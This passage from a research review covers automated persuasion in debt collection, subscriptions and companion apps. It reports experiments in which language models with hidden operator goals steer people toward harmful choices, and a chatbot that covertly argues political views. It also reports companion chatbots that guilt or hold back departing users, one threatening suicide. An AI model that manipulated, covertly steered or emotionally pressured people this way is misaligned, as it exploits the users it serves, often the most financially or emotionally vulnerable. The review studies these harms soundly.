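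In the randomized experiment, the shortfall grew to 12 points by day 5. Human callers then took over and cut it to 2 points by day 10. It was down to 0.8 points at day 30 but barely shrank over the next 11 months. Among borrowers who had only had human callers, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 points higher among those who had started with AI callers, and still 1.3 points higher at the twelfth payment.

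Surprisingly, four days of calls from a machine still mattered a year later. Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start has this effect. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, but the difference lasted only three days. Those who started with an inexperienced human caller paid 1.1 points less, and this gap also closed within days. But neither start was nearly as weak as starting with AI, so a human caller as ineffective as the machine might have done the same lasting damage.

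### Promises and shame

Debt collectors routinely ask for promises like the one Dana made on day 21, and in the Chinese data these promises appear to work much better for human callers than for AI callers. Choi and colleagues compared the first call each borrower answered on day 2. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

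Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise to an AI. By the end of the day, those who had promised a human were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid than those who had promised an AI. Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who promised to pay were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who did not. Among those who spoke to an AI, the difference was 13 points.

People who already plan to pay are more willing to promise, so these figures don't prove that promises cause payment. AI callers counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers could also count promises to pay the next day. That difference should have made people who promised a human look slower to pay, yet they paid sooner. Choi and colleagues think people may feel less obliged to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking a promise to one.

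*AI in Debt Collection* (2026), a study of how European consumers react to automated collectors, fits this explanation. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, the study covered 11 countries and used scripted calls from a human or an AI voice. Consumers feel less shame with an AI collector, which makes it easier to talk to but may also make it easier to refuse.

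A system rewarded for payments would therefore gain by sounding human, or by making a promise feel binding in some other way. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which an AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. Its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Disclosure could cost a collector a lot of money, so a learning system would be unlikely to disclose unless a rule required it.

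### What pressure was worth

Human callers also used a harsher tactic, phoning the borrower's "emergency contacts." Each borrower had named two when signing up, typically parents and colleagues, who had no legal duty to repay the loan. In the randomized experiment before April 2022, the share of calls going to these contacts by day 4 was 19 percentage points higher for human callers than for AI callers. The lender then banned all calls to emergency contacts until day 5.

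After the ban, the human callers' lead through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Choi and colleagues conclude that calling the contacts is a potent tactic. The drop of about 4 points is a rare clue to how much a hard limit costs a collector, though it probably overstates the cost. By late 2021, software upgrades had raised AI collections over the first five days by 3 points, which would have narrowed the lead anyway. The human callers could also still phone the contacts from day 5.

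On day 2, human callers phoned each of their borrowers about six times on average, and AI callers nearly five times. The lender assigned borrowers to human callers at random, so Choi and colleagues could compare callers with different habits. Those who usually made more calls did not reliably collect more. Callers whose average gap between calls was 11 minutes shorter collected slightly more, by 1.4 points. On this evidence, a modest cap on the number of calls would cost the lender little, while a rule that spaced them out might cost somewhat more.

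AI callers cost almost nothing per call, so a lender may prefer them even if they collect less. After Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, AI and human callers did about equally well on small debts over the long run. Humans still did better when larger debts counted for more. The calculation leaves out the costs of hiring and managing people and of developing the software.

The AI callers in the study date from about 2021 and could not hold an open-ended conversation. Newer language models are much more persuasive, so the gap between AI and human callers could now be smaller or even reversed. No comparable field trial of newer voice agents had been found by December 2026. The upgrades made during the study are weak evidence of how newer models would perform, since they mainly improved speech recognition and language understanding. They brought in money earlier but left less for human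 callers to collect, and the total collected after a year did not measurably change.

### Choosing whom to call

Another kind of system leaves the talking to people and decides only whom they should call. The approach that van de Geer, Wang and Bhulai (2018), in *Where's my money*, developed with a Dutch collection agency works in four steps:

1. Describe each debtor's current state, including the amount owed, the days in collection and the number of calls so far.
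2. Predict the chance that the debtor will pay in full before legal action, using the records of past debtors who reached the same day.
3. Predict it again as if the agency had made one more call.
4. Call the debtors for whom the extra call adds the most, until the day's calling capacity runs out.

Suppose two debtors owe €300 each. A call would raise the first debtor's chance of paying from 90% to 91%, and the second's from 40% to 48%. The call adds an expected €3 in repayment from the first debtor and €24 from the second, so the second gets the call. Ranking debtors by their chance of paying would send the call to the first, who would probably have paid anyway.

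The predictions came from the records of 80,138 people who owed money to one insurance company. Business rules, not chance, had determined who received calls. The predicted benefit of another call could therefore partly reflect the kind of people the agency had called, so the method needed a field test.

In early 2018, van de Geer and colleagues randomly assigned 921 new debtors to the agency's old rules or to the new method. The agency made 1,064 calls under the new method and 1,355 under the old rules, or about 20% fewer per debtor. The average recovery rate was 65% under the new method and 57% under the old rules. The share of debtors who paid in full was 3.6 points higher under the new method, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. The 8-point difference in recovery rate is more impressive, though they reported no margin of error for it.

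A larger Dutch trial supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) reports on 7,839 borrowers whom a collection agency randomly divided into two groups in June 2020. Human collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team of people called both groups. By January 2021, the algorithm's group had repaid more and received fewer calls. Zhou registered the trial in 2024, more than three years after it ended, so the registration can't rule out that someone chose what to report after seeing the results.

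These trials are the best support for the claim that learning systems can reduce the number of contacts. But people made the calls in both trials, and van de Geer and colleagues assumed a limit on the number of calls per day. An agency with AI callers would not face the same limit.

### Who gets more of the pressure

Some debtors can get more calls even when the average number falls. Van de Geer and colleagues say that their method generally gave more attention to "difficult" debtors. It called people more often if they had been in collection for a long time, had answered the phone before or had contacted the collector themselves. Calling people who answer makes sense for the agency, but it means that debtors who pick up the phone, or call to explain a problem, get more calls as a result.

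This does not yet meet the earlier definition of targeting, because nobody checked whether those debtors were vulnerable. Some of the calls may also have helped, since the agency's callers could negotiate payment plans and defer payments. A person who gets in touch because they have lost their job might want that kind of arrangement. The trial's results don't distinguish calls that arranged a plan from calls that pressed for immediate payment.

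The algorithm in Zhou's trial had even more information. It found useful signals in collectors' typed notes about borrowers, including signs of what motivated people to pay or stopped them from paying. Such notes can reveal who is distressed, as the opening message did in the invented portfolio. In the trial, the algorithm used the notes only to make decisions about calls, but a system could also use them to choose what to say.

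Threats may not work very well in this setting. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, a commentary for consumer bankruptcy lawyers, notes that discussing the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment in the Dutch data. If that holds generally, the $30 in the invented example is too high, and a payment reward would give a system less incentive to frighten people.

Data from Chinese microloans are less reassuring. In *Personalizing Debt Collections*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to improve on a lender's strict sequence of increasingly intrusive steps. The learned strategy used 63% fewer collection actions and raised the recovery rate by 8%, and a field experiment supported its economic value. In *When Less Is More* (2023), the same researchers studied "harsh" actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the debt. Their algorithm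 cut these by 49% when it planned for each installment separately and by 60% when it planned for the whole loan.

Much of the harshness was unprofitable, which is good news for borrowers. But the gentler strategies worked better only for borrowers with good socioeconomic backgrounds who had missed payments at particular stages of the loan. In other cases, the original intense strategy collected more. A lender that followed this advice would be gentle with many of its better-off customers and keep notifying the friends and relatives of the rest.

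This is the closest the field evidence comes to the pattern in the invented portfolio. People from modest backgrounds are not necessarily in distress, and other differences in the borrowers or their loans might explain part of the difference. Still, the split came from asking which strategy brought in the most money, and the researchers did not set out to build a harsh system for poorer people.

On the small loans in Choi and colleagues' study, AI callers trailed human callers over a year by only about 2 points with borrowers who had high credit scores, but by more with low scorers. Choi and colleagues suggest that high scorers mainly need a reminder, while low scorers find it harder to pay and need more persuasion. A system that assigned callers to maximize long-run collections would therefore tend to send its most persuasive callers to the people who find it hardest to pay. The larger loans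 complicate this picture, because a few days of AI calls on those loans did the least damage with low scorers.

### Which text messages work

Milder influence seems to work best on people who are better off. *Behavioral Messages and Debt Repayment* (Barboni, Cárdenas and de Roux, 2022) reports an experiment with 7,063 late-paying customers of a large Colombian bank. The researchers randomly divided the customers into a control group, which got no messages, and six groups that each got a different text once a week until they had paid. Apart from these texts, the bank contacted customers only to send the notices that the law requires.

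Over the first five weeks, 59% of the control group was late in an average week. Getting a text lowered this by 2.3 percentage points on average. The most effective text, which told customers that 8 out of 10 Colombians pay their loans on time and urged them to join that group, lowered lateness by about 4.5 points. A text about the peace of mind that comes from doing one's duty lowered it by about 2.7 points. The reminder that late payers owe extra interest had almost no effect, even though it was the one that gave customers a financial reason to pay.

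The social comparison would be hard to classify under a rule against manipulation. If the figure is true, the text gives accurate information, and it is far gentler than a call to someone's mother. But how many other people pay on time has little to do with whether a customer can afford to pay this week, so the text probably works through a wish to belong or a fear of being in the minority.

Barboni and colleagues used machine learning to find out who responded. The texts worked best for customers with higher credit scores and for those with credit cards or consumer loans, and they had no clear effect on people with mortgages. One message, which said that on-time payments help the bank invest in housing and the fight against climate change, seemed to make customers with the lowest incomes more likely to pay late. That finding came from a search across many customer traits and six messages,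 so it may not hold elsewhere. In a second experiment, with 8,019 customers who were up to date on their payments, the texts made no difference.

People wrote these messages and the bank assigned them at random, so no system was learning. A contextual bandit could automate the choice of text for each customer. *Multi-armed bandit models and machine learning* (2020), a vendor's account by the debt collection company TrueAccord, describes using bandits to choose each debtor's message and channel.

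If such a system could only choose among these texts, the worst it could do to a low-income customer is send an annoying message. But the results suggest that mild texts are less effective for people with low credit scores. If the options also included calls to relatives, a system rewarded for payments could start using those calls on people who hadn't paid after the texts. Choosing which options the system has may therefore protect borrowers more than any change to how it learns.

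### What happened to the borrowers

Paying a debt is often good for the person who pays it. At the Chinese lender, borrowers who were 90 days late went on record as defaulters, could not borrow there again and might have trouble booking a hotel without a deposit. But the money they repaid, like Dana's $100, could have been spare or part of the rent, so extra repayment is not evidence of either benefit or harm.

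These field studies tracked repayment, lateness and the number of contacts, but not whether borrowers missed other bills, went without food or medicine, or became ill. The registration of Zhou's trial lists repayment as the only outcome. *AI in Debt Collection* is about how people feel when they deal with a collector. That matters, but a borrower can feel respected during a call and still be unable to buy groceries afterward.

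Some researchers also subtract other costs from the reward. *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning*, for example, subtracts the future profit a lender loses when a customer leaves, though this is still a loss to the lender rather than the borrower. In tests on customer data, the standard version of the learning method generally did worse than hand-written rules, and a more cautious version did about as well as them.

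Choi and colleagues come closest to following borrowers over time, since they looked at the next 12 monthly payments. But those payments went to the same lender, which counts a missed payment as a loss whatever the reason, so the results are open to opposite readings. Borrowers who started with AI callers may have missed more payments because they resented the company, as Choi and colleagues believe, or because they felt freer to pay for something more urgent first.

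*Access to credit and financial health*, a New York Fed staff report, evaluates debt collection in general by its effects on consumers' finances. A collector that already assigns borrowers at random could measure such effects without a new kind of trial, by comparing the groups' credit records or asking borrowers a few questions. At the Chinese lender, human callers had collected an extra 12 yuan out of every 100 overdue by day 5. A short survey about rent, food and new borrowing could have shown where that money came from.

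## Experiments on automated persuasion

The AI callers at the Chinese lender followed a script, and people wrote the texts that the Colombian bank sent. In several experiments, mostly with paid volunteers, a program has instead learned which message to send or written the whole conversation itself. The volunteers don't owe money as part of the experiment, so the results are better evidence of how well software can persuade than of what borrowers would pay.

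### How a bandit picks a message

Most bandits that choose persuasive messages use *Thompson sampling*, which balances sending the message that looks best against testing the others. It has four steps:

1. For each message, keep a probability distribution over how well it works. This is wide at first because the system knows little.
2. When the next person comes up, draw one value at random from each message's distribution.
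3. Send the message with the highest draw.
4. Record the result and update that message's distribution, which usually gets narrower.

Suppose a lender tests a plain reminder against a text saying that most people pay on time. Six of the 20 people who got the reminder have paid, and so has one of the five who got the other text. If the system started by treating all payment rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its estimates now average 32% for the reminder and 29% for the other text. The second estimate is much less certain, so the system's random draws for that text vary more, and the next person still has about a 41% chance of getting it. Once the lender has 60 payments from 200 reminders and 20 from 100 of the other text, the chance of getting the other text falls to about 3%.

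The method can also use personal features. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a list of numbers, b, represents the situation for each possible message. The system keeps a probability distribution over the weights for these numbers. To choose a message, it draws one set of weights, predicts each message's result by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products, and sends the message with the highest prediction. Mood can affect the choice only if b includes a combination such as "low mood and a web link", because a weight on mood alone changes every message's prediction by the same amount.

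### Three trials

*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) reports a December 2021 experiment in which about 3,000 people each saw one of eight charities. Participants gave no money but rated, on a scale from −10 to 10, how "people like you" would feel about a $1,000 donation to that charity.

In their simulations, Thompson sampling stopped selecting some charities too early to produce good data for a final rule. They therefore used a related method that fits 50 decision trees to random samples of the past data and sets each charity's chance of selection according to how many trees pick it. That chance can't fall below a minimum, which slowly shrinks. Ratings averaged 3.37 while this system was learning, compared with an estimated 1.91 under random assignment. The second figure is so imprecise that the true gain could be anywhere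 from nothing to about 3 points.

Kumar and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with 1,100 people who had signed up for eight weeks of text messages through the nonprofit Mental Health America. The system made decisions such as whether to include a web link and whether to explain the reason for an exercise. For each decision, it was equally likely to use Thompson sampling or random choice. Users could then rate how helpful the messages were.

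Messages with links got better ratings, and Thompson sampling sent them somewhat more often than random choice did. The extra links alone explain only about 7% of the gain from using Thompson sampling to decide whether to include a link, because messages with and without links both got better ratings under it than under random choice. The system may have been matching links to the right people and moments. But it received ratings for only 9.5% of its choices, from 230 people, so luck could also explain much of the gain.

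Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, combined a bandit algorithm with a language model. The bandit picked one of four types of message encouraging exercise, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text using the person's account of their day. For four weeks, the researchers randomly reassigned each of 54 people to a method every day. Participants rated how acceptable they found each message from 1 to 5.

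| Trial | Scale | Random choice | Bandit | Gain as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athey and colleagues, charities | −10 to 10 | 1.91 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Kumar and colleagues, web link | 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 8% |
| Kumar and colleagues, explanation | 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Song and colleagues, fixed messages | 1 to 5 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 4% |

The last gain could easily be chance, and it disappeared when Song and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and message types. When the language model wrote the messages, the average rating rose to 3.79, whether the bandit or the language model had picked the type. Writing a message for the person therefore mattered much more than picking the right type, although the fixed messages were also shorter, which may have lowered their ratings.

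### Whether personal features helped

Personal features clearly helped in the charity experiment. A rule that chose a charity from people's survey answers got an average rating of 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice. Almost all the gain came from people for whom the rule chose the National Rifle Association, who rated it about 4 points higher than similar people rated Greenpeace. When the rule chose Planned Parenthood, it did worse than Greenpeace would have.

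Athey and colleagues also chose the charities so that targeting would improve results. In a pilot, liberals and conservatives both liked the Salvation Army, and no targeting rule clearly did better than showing it to everyone. The researchers left it out of the main experiment to illustrate the gains from personalizing.

In the mental-health trial, Thompson sampling did slightly better than random choice when it took mood into account, but Kumar and colleagues caution that such effects are hard to establish with so little data. The exercise trial recorded mood and stress but didn't use them to choose messages. It did use other features, such as people's confidence about exercising, but in the formula that Song and colleagues give, these add the same amount to the prediction for all four types of message, so they can't change which type comes out highest. A later analysis found little sign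 that such features affected which type people preferred.

On this evidence, personal features are most useful when people react in opposite ways to the same message, as steady and distressed borrowers do in the invented portfolio.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

A bandit algorithm can only choose from a set of options, whereas a language model can tailor its arguments to each person. A business that uses a language model as a chat assistant may also give it an *operator goal*, an aim that the customer does not see.

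Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss made-up decisions with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help. Two manipulative versions had instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

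In purchase decisions, the manipulative assistants multiplied the odds that a person would rate the hidden target above the best option by 5.2 without the list of tactics and by 8.0 with it. For emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the factors were 5.5 without the list and 5.7 with it. These factors apply to odds, so the share of people misled grows by a smaller factor. If 10% of people would have preferred the hidden target anyway, multiplying the odds by 5.2 raises that share to 37%, and multiplying them by 8.0 raises it to 47%.

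One of the harmful purchases had a low initial price, but its subscription fees eventually took it over the buyer's budget. A subscription business might well give its assistant the goal of selling something like that. Giving the assistant a list of manipulation tactics made no clear difference overall, so a business wouldn't need expertise in manipulation. But participants were acting out someone else's shopping problem and spent no money, and Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

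Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of chatting.

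In the studies about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how well it persuades people. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting.

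The model was most effective on financial questions. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a safe fund and a risky one while the model argued for one of them. Both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and more people then chose to invest a small bonus in their plan. The model did worse on health questions, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did.

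A company could pass an audit that counts manipulative phrases while its assistant steers customers just as effectively by choosing which facts to mention. Limiting the goals a company may give its assistant would address this more directly.

### Fundraisers, debaters and the flood of facts

In the spring of 2026, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, each person chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control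 group, while Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

In the same project, AI models changed people's political opinions more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. This was probably because the models wrote more. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

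This advantage might not carry over to phone calls, because people can't follow speech at 294 words a second. It could matter more in texts, emails and the chat windows where people try to cancel subscriptions. But the test at human speed covered only opinions, so the fundraising result may have had other causes.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of the earlier chats. This suggests a limit on how much one conversation could change a person's habits, but a debt collector needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through.

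### One conversation against eight weeks

Persuasion is much weaker when the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Among other participants, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

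About 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect of these passing remarks on them was about 0.06, only a sixth of the 0.36 from the full, open conversation.

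Covert influence worked better when the subject was guaranteed to come up. In another part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favorably to some of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. A debt call or cancellation chat is more like this test than like the eight weeks of ordinary use, because it is always about what the operator wants. The 1-point result is therefore reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into unrelated conversations, but not about automated debt collection.

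### Why the debt callers of 2021 did worse

The Chinese lender's AI callers collected less than its human callers, while Claude raised more than the canvassers. Part of the difference must be due to the technology, since the older system followed a script and could not respond to an unexpected objection or an unusual problem, while the newer models can respond to anything a person types.

The request in the donation experiment also differed from a debt collector's. Participants were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received, and facts about what the charity could do with it gave them a reason to donate. Most borrowers already know that they owe the money. A borrower with no money can't pay, however good the argument, and one who has to choose between paying the lender and the landlord may have good reasons to pay the landlord.

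The borrowers may also have felt less obligated to the AI callers than to human ones. The donors chose an amount right after the chat, so they had no promise to keep. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't tell the donors whether they were talking to a person or an AI, whereas the borrowers could easily tell.

Evidence on disclosure fits this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but disclosure sharply reduced sales in the loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues. People may judge an argument by its content regardless of its source, yet feel freer to refuse a machine than a person when asked for a commitment.

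So the donation result does not imply that a new AI caller would collect three times as much as a human. New AI callers are very probably better than the 2021 ones at explaining a bill or negotiating a payment plan. It is less clear that people would feel bound by a promise they made to an AI, at least if they knew it was one.

### Volunteers and people under financial stress

Because the researchers assigned people at random, these experiments are good evidence that the conversations caused the changes. They also show that a hidden goal can influence financial choices without elaborate tactics. The size of the effects on someone like Dana is much harder to estimate, partly because ethical rules keep the most relevant people and situations out of experiments. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real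 harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and they leave research on the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

The results could understate the effect of pressure on borrowers. Appeals to fear were associated with less persuasion in Akbulut and colleagues' studies, and the exercise messages about the downsides of inactivity got the lowest ratings in Song and colleagues' trial, but the volunteers had little to fear. A warning about court may have a very different effect on someone who has an unpaid debt and can't end the matter by closing a browser window.

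These experiments could also overstate the effect of automated persuasion in practice, because paid volunteers stay in a conversation. The political chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, while most of Zoey's call attempts never became conversations.

The mental-health trial probably came closest to studying people in distress, since its users came through a mental health charity. Almost four in five never rated a message, so the bandit learned what worked from the minority who did. A debt collector's system gets a result from everyone because it counts silence as $0, but it records the same $0 for a borrower who is ignoring the calls and one who is too frightened to answer.

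A lender could test how pressure affects distressed borrowers by removing some of it, since adding pressure for an experiment would be unethical. It could send only reminders to a random half of the borrowers who mention hardship, then compare how much the two groups pay. The results would replace the $5 and $30 in the invented portfolio with real numbers.

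## Studies of dark patterns and of chatbots that discourage leaving

A company can try to keep a customer by persuasion or by changing the screens the customer must go through to leave. Four kinds of dark pattern matter most for retention, and the fictional subscriber with the $15 streaming service could encounter all four in one attempt to cancel.

| Pattern | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
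| Obstruction | Adds steps or delays to the choice the company doesn't want | Signing up took one screen, and cancelling takes six |
| Guilt-laden wording, or *confirmshaming* | Makes refusing sound foolish or unkind | The cancel button reads "I don't care about my favorite shows" |
| Repeated offers, or *nagging* | Asks again after the person has refused | A third discount appears after the customer has turned down two |
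| Hidden exit | Puts the way out where few people will look | The cancel link is in small gray type at the bottom of the billing page |

A company can use most of these tactics without lying. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022), a presentation for California's privacy agency, lists obstruction and nagging among the patterns that rarely or never involve fraud. But obstruction was part of the FTC's case over Amazon Prime.

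### How common they are

Mathur, Acar and colleagues crawled popular English-language shopping sites for *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), an early large count of dark patterns. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of 11,286 sites (about 11%), according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). Many customers of an online shop buy one thing and leave, so this count is a poor guide to how often companies obstruct cancellation.

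In a 2024 review, officials from 27 authorities spent one week examining 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The FTC, which announced the results with two international consumer protection networks, said a large percentage of these sites and apps may use dark patterns. The reviewers selected the sites, so the result doesn't describe subscription services in general. They also could see only the designs, and it would take an experiment to find out whether a design changes what people choose.

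### What the designs do to people's choices

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran two such experiments on samples that matched the US adult population on traits such as age, race and education. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy and were then told that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, although nobody paid anything. Because they had to refuse a plan they supposedly already had, the task was closer to cancelling than to buying.

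A control group saw a plain choice to accept or decline the plan. The mild design replaced "decline" with "other options", which led to a screen where refusing meant choosing "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history". The aggressive design began the same way, then showed as many as three screens of text with 10-second countdowns. It ended with a confusing prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

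| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit the survey count as refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive design got the most people to accept the plan, but about 11% of those who saw it quit the survey, and those who refused the plan ended up in a worse mood. The mild design more than doubled acceptance with no meaningful backlash, which is why Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious. A company that watches for complaints would notice only the aggressive design.

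The other experiment, with 3,777 people, tested single patterns and varied the price. Raising the monthly fee from $8.99 to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants were also asked a trick question, whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, which meant accepting, but only half of those people knew that they had accepted. The other half had accepted by mistake, and a company's records would count them as sales.

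### Who was moved more

Luguri and Strahilevitz also compared people by education in the larger experiment:

| Education | Accepted with a plain choice | Accepted with dark patterns | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

The least educated group was still the least likely to accept the plan, but dark patterns raised its acceptance rate by more than twice as much as they raised the rate among graduates. A learning system would respond to the differences in the last column. Suppose that showing a dark pattern to 100 people loses the company goodwill worth as much as seven acceptances. The most profitable policy would be to show it only to people who didn't go beyond high school and give everyone else a plain choice. This is the same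 pattern as in the invented loan portfolio, but with real differences.

It is less clear how much of this is due to education and how much to money. In the first experiment, after adjustment for income and other traits, less educated people were still more likely to accept under the mild design, but the link with education was no longer significant under the aggressive one. Other research has found no relation between education and the ability to detect dark patterns, although a person can recognize a trick and still be too tired to click through six screens. None of these results isolates the effect of being short of money.

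### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

A chatbot can put the obstacle to leaving in the conversation. AI companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer characters that act as friends or romantic partners, and most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, so the app can detect exactly when they are about to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12–23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

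The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They found that 37% of replies on five of the apps were, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number of manipulative replies was much larger than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

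The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight of the manipulative replies described holding the user back, sometimes physically. These percentages come from short chats with a simulated new user, so they don't measure how often the apps do this to real long-term users.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot named Jessie, sent a farewell and got one of six replies. They could then press a prominent button to leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, or with a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

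| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
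| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted at one more thing. They stayed about 80 seconds longer and typed about 17 words. Part of this effect may not be due to manipulation, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the hint invited an answer. An honest question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow, might also have kept people for a while, but the experiment did not test one.

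The last column matters more than the 14-fold figure. The hint kept people longest, yet it was no more likely than a neutral goodbye to make them want to quit the app. Clingy and coercive replies kept people for less time and put them off. As with the mild design for the data protection plan, the most effective tactic provoked no backlash. A company that counts future losses would therefore learn to drop the coercive replies and keep the hint.

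### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under all the tactics but not for extra time, which is consistent with people writing back to object and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These ratings came after the conversation, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the random assignment is.

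The transcripts also show people being polite to the chatbot. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were courteous. After a chatbot role-played grabbing one person's arm, that person offered to come back after 8 p.m.

A further experiment compared 5-minute with 15-minute chats and found that the hint worked equally well after both, so it evidently doesn't depend on a relationship. Guilt might, but a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of that. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by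 contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that attached users can face much stronger pressure than Jessie's, but not how often they do.

Other evidence suggests that companion apps are not inherently addictive. The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

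### How this can happen without a designer

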